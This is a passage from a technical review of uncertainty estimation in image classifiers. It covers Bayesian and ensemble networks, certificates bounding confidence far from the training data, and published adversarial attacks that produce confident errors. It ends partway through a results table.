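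The Bayesian networks were no more accurate under attack than the ordinary ones. Their low accuracy would be acceptable if they were uncertain about the attacked images, but the detection scores show that they usually were not. With dropout, the networks tended to be less uncertain about attacked images than about clean ones. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, uncertainty was somewhat useful for detecting attacked images on MNIST, but worse than random rejection on FashionMNIST.

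An attack can also make inputs unrelated to the task hard to detect from the network's uncertainty. The Monte Carlo network trained on digits scored 84, which is nearly perfect, when the other half of the test images were unaltered pictures of clothing. After an attack lowered its uncertainty about the clothing pictures, it scored 47.

A defender of the ideal could reply that these networks were not close enough to it. Feng and colleagues used a network with only about 100,000 weights. The settings they list for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo give 20 steps per sample. Although these steps were larger than those in the CIFAR-10 study by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, the simulated particle travelled only about 1/35 as far. The results therefore refute the claim that Bayesian networks built in practice resist attack, but not the theorem, which applies only to networks that meet its premises.

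Detection results also vary with the attack. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) reports that total uncertainty was better at detecting a simple one-step attack, while epistemic uncertainty was better at detecting a stronger attack that takes many steps. A designer who does not know which attack to expect cannot rely on either result.

### Unfamiliar data without an attacker

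Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues came closest to the true posterior on a realistic network. They trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how well confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones. With photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the AUROC was 0.88 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 0.85 for a deep ensemble of 50 networks and 0.99 for a specialised detector. With images from CIFAR-100, which are more similar to the training data, the figures were 0.86, 0.85 and 0.88. So even a very compute-intensive approximation to the posterior often assigned more confidence to an unfamiliar image than to a familiar one.

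The Monte Carlo network was more accurate than the others on ordinary test images but the least accurate when the researchers blurred the images or added noise. A follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), reports 44% accuracy for this kind of network on heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, compared with 69% for ordinary training.

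They explain the problem with the corner pixels of MNIST, which are black in every training image. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weight attached to it has no effect on the training predictions, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Each sampled network therefore has random weights on these pixels, which disturb the prediction if noise lights up the corner of a test image. Ordinary training pushes unused weights towards zero, so the noise does not disturb an ordinary network's prediction.

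Low accuracy doesn't by itself violate the no-confident-error property. If random weights make the sampled networks disagree, the model can abstain on the noisy images and lose only coverage. Neither experiment reports how many of the extra errors were confident. The corner pixels do show that the prior determines how a Bayesian network behaves where it has no data. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues improved accuracy by choosing a different prior. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) reports large gains from another repair, ShiftMatch, which also helped non-Bayesian networks.

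An ensemble of ordinary networks has the opposite weakness. Its members all learn to ignore the corner, so they agree however the corner changes. This helps when the change is noise, but if the corner determined the true label of a new input, the members could all be confidently wrong.

### Whether the networks disagree in the right places

Recent studies have tested disagreement more directly, with mixed results. Bayesian methods seem to help when data are scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained networks on 5,000 or fewer images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found that Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar images better than the corresponding scores from single networks.

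In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) compared six methods, including dropout and two kinds of ensemble, on three artificial data sets with known true probabilities. All six were reasonably well calibrated, but none of the deep-learning methods was consistently uncertain about inputs far from the training data. Grefsrud and colleagues caution against generalising beyond their data sets, but a few simple counterexamples are enough to show that these methods do not guarantee such uncertainty.

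They also show why we can learn little about such inputs from good calibration. Suppose a region contains one training example, from class 1. A prior that treats all class frequencies as equally likely gives the next example a two-thirds chance of being in class 1. A different prior, which calibration tests implicitly favour, gives it a 100% chance. With thousands of examples, the two priors give almost the same answer. A calibration test consists mostly of inputs from well-covered regions, so it can hardly distinguish the two priors.

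A further difficulty with deep ensembles is that their members differ only through randomness in training, as *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out in a statistical analysis of what the spread among members measures. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that an ensemble never explicitly compares a new input with the training data. If the members have learned nearly the same function, their spread is small even where their shared prediction is wrong.

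*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports this pattern in networks that process graphs, meaning sets of objects and the links between them. The ensemble members made very similar predictions despite their different starting weights, and still agreed when the inputs shifted and the errors grew.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that disagreement can vanish where the learner is completely ignorant. In the example, inputs are either 0 or 1. Every training input is 0, and a coin flip decides each training label. A hidden bit determines the label at 1. The training data contain no information about this bit, so the true mutual information at 1 stays at 0.693 however many examples the learner sees. One labelled example at 1 would reduce it to zero.

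Suppose the members of an ensemble all learn the best available prediction at 1, which is 50% for each label. Their disagreement is then zero, so a model that abstains when disagreement is high would not abstain here, but one that abstains when predictive entropy is high would, because the average prediction is still an even split.

Young also analyses networks that fit a fixed training set exactly, which is closer to how engineers train deep ensembles. For these networks, the variance among the ensemble's members is proportional to $\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ controls the size of the random starting weights. A small enough $\alpha$ therefore makes the ensemble look certain about an input even when the training set provides no evidence about it.

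## Certificates of low confidence for trained networks

A certificate is a mathematical bound, computed for a particular trained network, that holds for every input in a stated region. For example, a certificate can prove, as testing cannot, that no image within a given distance of a noise image receives a confidence above 20%. However, an early general result about confidence far from the training data was negative for the most common type of network.

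### Why confidence grows far from the data

Most image classifiers are built from ReLUs, units that return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying nearly any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU network almost completely confident.

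The proof uses the fact that each ReLU is either on or off. While no unit switches, the network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix $V$ and adds a fixed vector $a$. The units therefore divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the vector of label scores is

$$z(x) = Vx + a.$$

Now multiply $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, so that $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them. From there on, the gap between the scores of two labels $k$ and $j$ is

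$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j),$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for label $k$. The leading label's gap over every other label grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the confidence approaches 1.

With two labels and a gap of $0.1\alpha$, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-0.1\alpha})$, which is 0.73 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 100$.

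The theorem requires that no two labels have identical rows in $V$, and it excludes the rare directions in which two labels tie for the lead. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating the condition on the rows. Temperature scaling only delays the effect. With a temperature of 10, the network in the example reaches a confidence of 0.99995 at $\alpha = 1{,}000$ instead of 100.

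Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, which don't behave this way. Their scores are sums of bell curves centred on the training inputs. Far from the data, all the curves are close to zero, so the labels get nearly equal probabilities.

The theorem is about confidence, which is harmful only where the network is wrong. But if inputs can be arbitrarily large, a ReLU network can avoid confident errors only by being right far from the origin in almost every direction, which is impossible where no label fits the input.

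Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. To test how much this limits overconfidence, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until an ordinary network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they moved the pixels back into the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

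They also tried to fix the problem through training. For each noise image, their method searched nearby for the image with the highest confidence and lowered the confidence there. On CIFAR-10, an attack that looked for confident images near noise found an average confidence of 100% in the ordinary network and 11% in the retrained one. But on CIFAR-100 photographs, which were also unfamiliar, average confidence was 76% for both networks. The retrained network was still a ReLU network, and scaling noise by a median factor of 45 made it 99.9% confident.

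### Ensembles and dropout far from the data

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the analysis to ensembles and dropout. Ulmer and Cinà increase one input feature and hold the others fixed. This is a realistic case for medical records, where one measurement may be far outside the usual range.

As the feature grows, each network in the ensemble eventually stays in one of its own regions. If every entry of $V$ in that region is non-zero, the network's predicted probabilities settle at fixed values. The average prediction, entropy, mutual information and variance among the networks then settle too, so past some point a more extreme input no longer raises the uncertainty.

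The uncertainty need not settle at a low level. Suppose five networks each become certain of one of two labels. If all five choose the same label, the entropy of their average prediction falls to zero. If they split four to one, it settles at 0.50, against a maximum of 0.69, and a model that abstains when entropy exceeds 0.4 would abstain. The theorem does not determine whether the networks will agree. In Ulmer and Cinà's plots for a simple two-dimensional data set, dropout and an ordinary ensemble left large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were less apparent for an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

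### Adding density models

A designer can avoid the ReLU problem by combining the classifier with a component whose behaviour far from the data is easy to control. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, add two density models. One estimates how probable an input is among images that belong to the task, $p(x \mid \text{in})$, and the other how probable it is among unrelated images, $p(x \mid \text{out})$. With $M$ labels, the probability of label $y$ becomes

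$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x, \text{in})\,p(x \mid \text{in}) + \frac{\lambda}{M}\,p(x \mid \text{out})}{p(x \mid \text{in}) + \lambda\,p(x \mid \text{out})}.$$

Here $p(y \mid x, \text{in})$ is the classifier's softmax output, and $\lambda$ expresses how common unrelated images are compared with task images. Meinke and Hein set $\lambda$ to 1. The formula is a weighted average of the softmax output and an even split among the labels. It can lower the confidence but never changes which label is most probable.

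Each density model is a sum of 100 bell curves, and training keeps all the curves for unrelated images wider than those for task images, so the task density falls faster with distance. In a one-dimensional example, the task density is a single bell curve with standard deviation 1 and the other density is one with standard deviation 2, both centred at zero. The ratio of the task density to the other is $2e^{-3x^2/8}$. With ten labels and a classifier that is always 100% confident, the combined confidence is 70% at $x = 0$, 16% at $x = 3$ and 10.02% at $x = 5$, close to the even split of 10%.

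Meinke and Hein prove this in general and give an explicit distance from the training data beyond which no label's probability exceeds $(1+\epsilon)/M$. The bound holds even if the classifier inside is a ReLU network that becomes ever more confident.

They also bound the confidence throughout a ball of radius $R$ around a chosen image $x_0$:

$$\max_{d(x,x_0)\le R} p(y \mid x) \le \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{1 + Mb/\lambda}{1 + b/\lambda}.$$

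The number $b$ is an upper limit on the density ratio in the ball. It follows from the triangle inequality, since an image in the ball can be at most $R$ closer to the centre of a task curve than $x_0$ is, and at most $R$ farther from the centre of an unrelated curve. With ten labels and $\lambda = 1$, a limit of about $b = 0.011$ guarantees that confidence stays below 11%.

Meinke and Hein tested their model on five standard image data sets. For each data set, they took 200 images of random noise and computed the largest ball around each image in which the model's confidence was provably at most 1.1 times what it would be if probability were spread evenly over the classes. They then attacked other methods by searching the same balls for an image on which the method was more confident than on a typical test image. The attacks succeeded for all 200 noise images on every data set against ordinary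 networks and deep ensembles, and for between 72.5% and 100% of them against dropout. No such attack could succeed against the certified model. Its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network.

The certificate does not constrain those 5.8% of test images. Where the task density is much higher than the other density, the formula returns almost exactly the softmax output, so the model can be as confident in an ordinary mistake as it was before.

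### A separately certified discriminator

Random noise is also the easiest kind of unrelated input. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, point out that sums of bell curves describe complex images too poorly to give guarantees closer to the task. They replace the density models with a small second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ that an image belongs to the task. With $K$ labels, the combined model is

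$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, \text{in})\,p(\text{in} \mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)\big).$$

The classifier's own confidence cannot exceed 1, so a bound on the discriminator is enough to bound the combined confidence:

$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} p(y \mid x') \le \frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} p(\text{in} \mid x') + \frac{1}{K}.$$

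If there are ten labels and the discriminator's output is at most 0.2 throughout the ball, the confidence is at most $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28$. The classifier can be any size because it doesn't need to be verified.

Meinke and colleagues bound the discriminator with interval arithmetic, which passes ranges instead of single numbers through the network. Suppose a ReLU unit computes $2x_1 - 3x_2$, where $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest possible value is $2(0.4) - 3(0.3) = -0.1$, which the ReLU turns into 0, and the largest is $2(0.6) - 3(0.1) = 0.9$. The next layer receives the range from 0 to 0.9 and computes its own ranges in the same way, and this continues up to the output.

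The method is fast and never wrong, but its ranges can be much too wide because it ignores how units depend on each other. For example, if two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width accumulates in a deep network, so Meinke and colleagues use a discriminator with only five layers, not counting pooling, and train it to keep the interval bound low around unrelated images.

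They also force the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. The ReLU units below that layer never output negative values, so if scaling up an input makes any of them grow, the final score falls without limit and $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ goes to zero. Confidence therefore approaches $1/K$ far from the data, under a mild condition on the network that held in every case they checked.

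To measure the certificate, they let each pixel value of an unrelated image change by up to 0.01, or about two and a half of 255 colour steps, in whichever way most raises the network's confidence. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for separating task images from unrelated ones. The "under attack" column uses the highest confidence that attacks found for each unrelated image, and the "guaranteed" column uses the proven upper bound on that confidence.

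| Task images | Unrelated images | Unaltered | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smooth noise | 99.9 | 38.8 | 38.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.6 | 17.4 | 17.3 |
| Nine kinds of animal | Flowers | 96.9 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| Nine kinds of animal | Aircraft | 99.8 | 67.9 | 67.4 |

An ordinary network has a guaranteed figure of zero in every row, and attacks reduce its AUROC to below 1%. The combined model achieves its guarantees with almost no loss of accuracy (94.99% on CIFAR-10, against 95.01%).

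The guaranteed figures are still far below what a user would need. For house numbers, 53.3% means that the network is provably more confident on a random CIFAR-10 image than on the worst-case version of a random house number only about half the time. A better proof technique would hardly help, because attacks already reduce the network's performance to within a percentage point of the guarantee.

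A user also has to pick a threshold, for example the one at which the model answers 95% of task images. Meinke and colleagues report that no method, including theirs, could prove a non-trivial limit on the share of altered unrelated images that pass such a threshold. They also considered scoring a model by its worst unrelated test image. This is closer to the strict property, but they rejected it because a single image on which the model is confident would bring the score close to zero.

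### Networks with random weights

A Bayesian or dropout network is harder to verify because its confidence is an average over many settings of the weights. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) verifies properties of such averages, such as that the average confidence stays below a chosen limit for every image in a ball. Interval arithmetic can handle random weights by giving each weight a range, as it does each input, but the resulting bound must then hold even if every weight takes its worst value at once.

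A network with one hidden unit illustrates their alternative. The input $x$ lies between 0 and 1. Dropout switches the unit off half the time, so its value $h$ is $4x$ or 0 with equal probability. The confidence in the first of two labels is $c(h) = 1/(1+e^{-h})$. At $x = 1$ this is 0.982 with the unit on and 0.5 with it off, so the average over dropout is at most 0.741. Interval arithmetic uses only the range of $h$, from 0 to 4, and returns the bound 0.982.

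Berrada and colleagues introduce a function $\lambda(h)$, which they call a functional multiplier. Adding and subtracting it does not change the average, so for every $x$

$$\mathbb{E}[c(h)] = \mathbb{E}[c(h) - \lambda(h)] + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(h)] \le \max_h\,[c(h) - \lambda(h)] + \max_x\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda(h) \mid x].$$

The bound is valid for any function $\lambda$, and it splits one problem about the whole network into separate problems about its parts. With $\lambda(h) = 0.105h$, the first maximum is 0.671 and the second is 0.210, which gives a bound of 0.881. If the model abstains below 90% confidence, this bound proves that it always abstains, which the interval bound could not prove. Choosing $\lambda = c$ gives the exact answer, 0.741, but in a real network computing the second maximum is then as hard as solving the original problem. Berrada and colleagues therefore use simple functions,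 one for each layer, and adjust them by gradient descent to make the bound as low as possible.

They applied the method to networks whose designers had not trained them to be easy to verify. The task was to separate familiar images from unrelated ones that an adversary may alter. The table gives AUROC in percent:

| Network | Familiar and unrelated images | Largest change to a pixel | Guaranteed by intervals | Guaranteed by multipliers | Under attack |
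|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, small | Digits, letters | 0.01 | 55.4 | 65.0 | 86.9 |
| Bayesian, small | Digits, letters | 0.05 | 18.9 | 36.1 | 88.8 |
| Dropout | Digits, letters | 0.05 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 44.0 |
| Dropout, larger | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 67.4 |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns, which are far apart in every row. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one 8-bit colour step, so the balls in the last row contain no other 8-bit image. Even so, verifying one image took about seven minutes.

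The number of labels also limits the method. Its exact treatment of the softmax checks $3^d$ cases for $d$ labels, which is 59,049 for ten labels and about $5 \times 10^{47}$ for a hundred. The certificate applies to the exact average over the random weights, but a deployed dropout network averages a small number of samples, so it can by chance be more confident than the bound allows.

### Searching a modelled distribution

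Certificates for balls around chosen images don't cover the inputs between the balls. Searching the entire input space covers those inputs, but it also finds confident outputs on static. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) restricts the search to images that are plausible under a model of the data.

The method uses a flow model, a reversible network that turns simple random numbers into images and can also compute how probable each image is. Its design makes the set of images above a given probability density correspond to a simple flat-sided shape in the space of random numbers. A verifier can then search this shape, treating the flow model and the classifier as one network.

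Abu Zaid and colleagues tried this on digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, with classifiers that were about 90% accurate. They used a solver to search for images that a classifier labelled 0 or 9 with a high score. The solver returned noise without the flow model and oddly shaped but recognisable digits with it. The researchers judged the labels reasonable but the confidence too high, so the search found poor calibration rather than confident errors.

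The exact solver scaled poorly, reaching its 200-second limit on a region that a faster, approximate verifier handled in 20 milliseconds. A proof from either depends on the quality of the flow model, because the search excludes real images to which that model assigns a low density.

A related approach computes bounds on the probability of an unwanted output, instead of determining whether one exists. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) presents an algorithm that divides the input space into boxes and bounds the network's output on each, using interval arithmetic or a tighter method. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over eight equal boxes. If the bounds prove that the output is always acceptable in five boxes and never in one, the probability of an unacceptable output is between 12.5% and 37.5%. The algorithm then splits the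 two undecided boxes and repeats the process.

Boetius and colleagues report that their method took an average of 21 seconds on a set of aircraft collision avoidance problems, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier method. The networks in these problems have only five inputs. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, cutting each of the 3,072 colour values in half once would produce more than $10^{924}$ boxes, although a good algorithm would be designed to avoid most of these cuts. Boetius and colleagues also leave out Bayesian neural networks, because a network usually has far more random weights than inputs. Their method could prove that a network is rarely confident on some modelled distribution of unrelated inputs, but such a proof would still allow some confident errors.

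### Certified calibration

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, bound how much small changes to the inputs can worsen a model's calibration over a whole test set. They first show that calibration can become much worse even if no predicted label changes, so monitoring accuracy alone would not detect the problem. On ImageNet, label-preserving changes of at most 2/255 to each colour value raised an ordinary network's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%.

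Their certificate builds on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. Smoothing gives a radius within which the label of the smoothed classifier cannot change, and lower and upper limits $l$ and $u$ on its confidence. (These hold with high probability, because they rest on samples.) If the label is right, an adversary does most harm to the Brier score by pushing the confidence down to $l$. If the label is wrong, the adversary pushes it up to $u$. The worst possible Brier score over $N$ images is therefore

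$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\right).$$

If a network gives three right answers with confidence 0.9 and one wrong answer with confidence 0.6, its Brier score is 0.098. An adversary who can move each confidence by up to 0.1 can raise the score to at most 0.153.

The calibration error is harder to bound because its usual estimate sorts predictions into bins by confidence, and an attack can move predictions between bins. Emde and colleagues write the worst case as an optimisation problem and solve it approximately. The solver may not find the worst case, so the result is an estimate, not a proven bound.

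The CIFAR-10 comparison was between models whose certified accuracy was close to the best obtained. For changes of Euclidean length up to 0.05, the estimated worst calibration error was 10.9%, and training against attacks on calibration reduced it to 10.0%. For changes of up to 1.0, the same training reduced it from 56.4% to 47.1%, and the models were provably right on only 35% to 38% of images. Each estimate leaves out the images for which smoothing cannot certify the label at that radius.

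### The missing specification

The certificates cover different sets of inputs and bound different quantities:

| Certificate | Inputs covered | Quantity bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Density models | Everything beyond a computed distance from the data, and balls around noise images | Confidence |
| Separate discriminator | Balls around chosen unrelated images, and almost every direction in the limit | Confidence |
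| Functional multipliers | Balls around chosen unrelated images | Average confidence over random weights |
| Search with a flow model | Images that the flow model considers plausible | Score of the predicted label |
| Branch and bound | A modelled distribution of inputs | Probability of an unwanted output |
| Certified calibration | Balls around test images with certified labels | Average over the test set |

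None of these certificates covers the set of inputs on which the network is wrong, because a verifier can only check a condition written as a formula. The network's weights define its label $f(x)$ and its uncertainty score $u(x)$, but the no-confident-error property also involves the true label $y(x)$, and nobody has a formula for the true label of a photograph.

Better verification software cannot guarantee that a network's uncertainty is high wherever the network is wrong. A program that examines only the weights would issue the same certificate if the true label of a confidently answered input were different, and the network's answer would then be a confident error. Adding the training data is not enough either because, as with the version space strategy, they determine the labels of new inputs only if we assume something about the true labelling.

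Existing certificates use assumptions that are easy to state. One is that no label fits noise or unrelated images, so every confident answer on them counts as an error. Berrada and colleagues also propose that uncertainty should rise as the input becomes noisier, a condition that does not involve the true label either. A network can satisfy these sensible conditions and still confidently mistake a clear photograph of a cat for a dog.

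Researchers usually assume that the true label stays the same throughout a small ball around a labelled image. Under that assumption, the limits that Emde and colleagues compute for each image would be enough to prove the full property on some balls. Where the classifier is right, it is enough to show that its label cannot change within the ball. Where it is wrong, the upper limit on its confidence must also be below the level at which it answers. A designer could count the test images that meet these conditions. The proof would cover the balls around those images, but almost no new photograph falls inside such a ball.

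A generative model can supply labels for a larger region. In one test, Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a flow model only on images of zeros and proved that a classifier labels everything in part of the flow model's most plausible region as 0. This proves the classifier correct there if every image in that part really is a zero. But the flow model is itself a trained network, and nobody has proved that this part contains only zeros.

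For some tasks, an exact formula does exist for when an answer is wrong. If a network factorises numbers, its answer is wrong exactly when the factors do not multiply to the input or are not all prime. But a system can then check each answer as it arrives and abstain if it is wrong, without any uncertainty score. A certificate would be useful only if the formula were too slow or too large to use in operation, as with the aircraft networks, which engineers trained to replace a lookup table that took up too much memory. A verifier on the ground could compare a network with the table across the five inputs.

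## Attack experiments that search for confident errors

Nobody can write a formula for the true label of a photograph, but people can agree on what it shows. A single clear picture that a model confidently mislabels is therefore enough to refute the no-confident-error property. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a public contest to find such pictures. They wanted models that never make confident mistakes, both to stop deliberate attacks and to prevent accidents.

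### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In the contest, a classifier receives a picture and returns "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It may abstain on at most 20% of a private set of ordinary pictures and must be right about the rest. It may abstain on any number of the pictures an attacker submits. The rules therefore amount to the no-confident-error property with at least 80% coverage, where the set $S$ contains every picture that clearly shows a bird or a bicycle.

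In the contest announced in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), attackers receive the trained model and all its source code. They may submit any picture, including one unrelated to the organisers' photographs. An attack succeeds if every human judge sees a bird and the classifier labels the picture "bicycle", or the reverse. The announcement lists pictures that the organisers would reject, such as a bird riding a bicycle, an aerial view of a park, and random noise.

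One successful attack breaks a defence. The first defence to survive 90 days under attack wins half the prize money, and the other half goes to attackers.

Brown and colleagues deliberately chose an easy task, telling birds from bicycles. People can do this in almost any clear picture, and ordinary networks can reach perfect accuracy on test photographs, so a defence that fails must fail in the worst case. The organisers required open source code because they were looking for models that make no confident mistakes, rather than models whose mistakes are merely hard to find.

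Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. One attack rotated and shifted the pictures, and two others searched for small changes to the pixels. The scoreboard kept by Google Brain gives each network's accuracy at 80% coverage:

| Network | Ordinary pictures | Rotations and shifts | Small change to any pixel | Small total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
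| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The main contest was to start once somebody had conclusively beaten these attacks, but it seems never to have started. The project's home page still carries a notice that the organisers are verifying Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing the launch, and it lists results only from the warm-up.

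The perfect score is weak evidence for the property. Brown and colleagues expected many networks to do well in the warm-up by fitting these particular attacks, and to fail against others. The last column also covers only 100 attacked pictures, so the failure rate could be up to 3% even against the same attack.

### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

A year before the contest, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed how much a detector's success depends on what the attacker knows. They tested ten detectors from seven recent papers on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs or both. Some attackers did not know about the detector. Others knew its design but had to train their own copy to practise on. The strongest attackers had the detector itself and could run an adaptive attack, designed to fool the classifier and pass the detector at the same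 time.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against attacks that were not designed to evade them. The designers had mostly tested against weak attacks. For example, one detector that reads the network's inner layers caught 99% of the images from simple attacks on CIFAR-10. It caught 81% from a stronger attack and also rejected 28% of ordinary images. A statistical test for differences between two sets of images could not distinguish 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images from 10,000 natural ones.

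Some early detectors succeeded because of quirks in the data. One worked on MNIST because the border of a digit image is almost always black and the attacks had slightly brightened it. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the detector found no difference between attacked and natural images there. Another detector measured how closely the network's internal representation of an image resembled those of training images. It worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it rated the attacked image as more normal than the original in 80% of cases.

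Other detectors failed only when the attacker took them into account. Two of them, which used a network trained to recognise attacked images, caught at least 98% of the MNIST images from unaware attackers and none from those who took the detector into account. To evade detection, attackers had to make changes only 10% to 13% larger, in Euclidean distance, than they would have needed without a detector.

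The detector closest to this report's subject uses dropout and rejects an image if the predictions from 30 runs vary too much. It caught 75% of attacked images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attackers were unaware of it.

Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on dropout also failed. The detector still caught 60% of the images, a result that could have passed for a fairly robust defence. They then found that the attack's search method was bad at minimising the quantity they had chosen, so they switched to the simpler goal of making many randomly thinned copies of the network all give the same wrong label. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

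Dropout made the attack harder. The changes to the images had to be 80% larger on MNIST, which made them almost visible, and about five times larger on CIFAR-10, where they remained imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken. It may have enlarged the ball around each image that contains no confident errors. The experiment cannot establish how large that ball is, because a better attack might find a confident error closer to the image.

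Keeping the network secret would not have helped much. On MNIST, attacks developed on a separately trained dropout network fooled the target network in 90% of cases, and in 98% when the changes to the images were another 15% larger.

### Attacks on the uncertainty score alone

The attackers in these experiments had to change the network's label while keeping its uncertainty low. An attacker can also start from an ordinary input that the network already mislabels, and then only has to lower the network's uncertainty. Every network makes some mistakes on ordinary inputs, and a selective classifier is safe only because it is uncertain about them.

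*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) presents an attack on the confidence estimates of networks trained on ImageNet. The attacker computes the direction in which a small change to the image raises the network's confidence, then moves the image in that direction if the network's answer is wrong and in the opposite direction if it is right. If a change would alter the predicted label, the attacker halves it and tries again. Accuracy therefore stays exactly the same, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack.

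The attack had full access to the EfficientNet network and could change each colour value by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 of 255 colour steps. It almost reversed the network's confidence ranking. Among the 20% of answers the network was most confident about, nearly all were wrong, although its overall accuracy was still 77.67%.

Galil and El-Yaniv summarise the damage by averaging the selective risk over all levels of coverage. For EfficientNet, the attack raised this average from 6.9% to 55.3%. Ordering the answers at random would give 22.3%, the network's error rate, and ranking every wrong answer ahead of every right one would give 55.8%. The attack therefore did almost as much harm as possible without changing a predicted label.

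They also tested attackers who could see only the labels that the network returned, and who worked out the changes on other networks. The limit was again 0.005:

| Uncertainty score | Average selective risk before | Average selective risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, EfficientNet | 6.9% | 18.5% |
| Softmax confidence, ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 43.7% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks | 6.4% | 27.9% |
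| Dropout, VGG16 | 8.6% | 18.9% |

The attackers worked out these changes on ResNet-50 networks, which partly explains why the single ResNet-50 did worst.

SelectiveNet, which has a built-in option to reject, did no better under an attack with full access. One version, trained on CIFAR-10, answers 64.8% of the test images. The attack raised the error rate among its answers from 0.12% to 7.96%, or from about 8 confident errors to about 516 on 10,000 images. The network makes 517 errors in total, so nearly every mistake that it would have rejected now passed as a confident answer.

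The attacker must know the true labels, or have another model that predicts them well, to know which way to push each image, which limits the practical threat. In the attack with full access to EfficientNet, the changes also averaged only about two-thirds of a colour step, so rounding to the whole steps stored in ordinary image files would erase some of them. Larger changes avoid this problem. With changes averaging about seven steps, attackers who saw only the labels raised EfficientNet's average selective risk to 30.1%.

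Despite both reservations, the property fails on small balls around ordinary images, because it must hold at every point of each ball, whether or not an attacker would know which image to pick.

### Unrelated images that look familiar

An attacker needs no labels when the images are unrelated to the task, because every answer is wrong. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The networks abstained when their confidence was below 90%. The attack raised a network's confidence in whichever label it already scored highest.

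Zeng and colleagues included three methods designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs. DUQ measures how far an input lies from the centre of each class, while DUE and SNGP replace the last layer of the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can represent uncertainty away from the data. The table shows the share of house numbers that each method rejected, by the largest permitted change to a colour value:

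| Method | No change | 4 of 255 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
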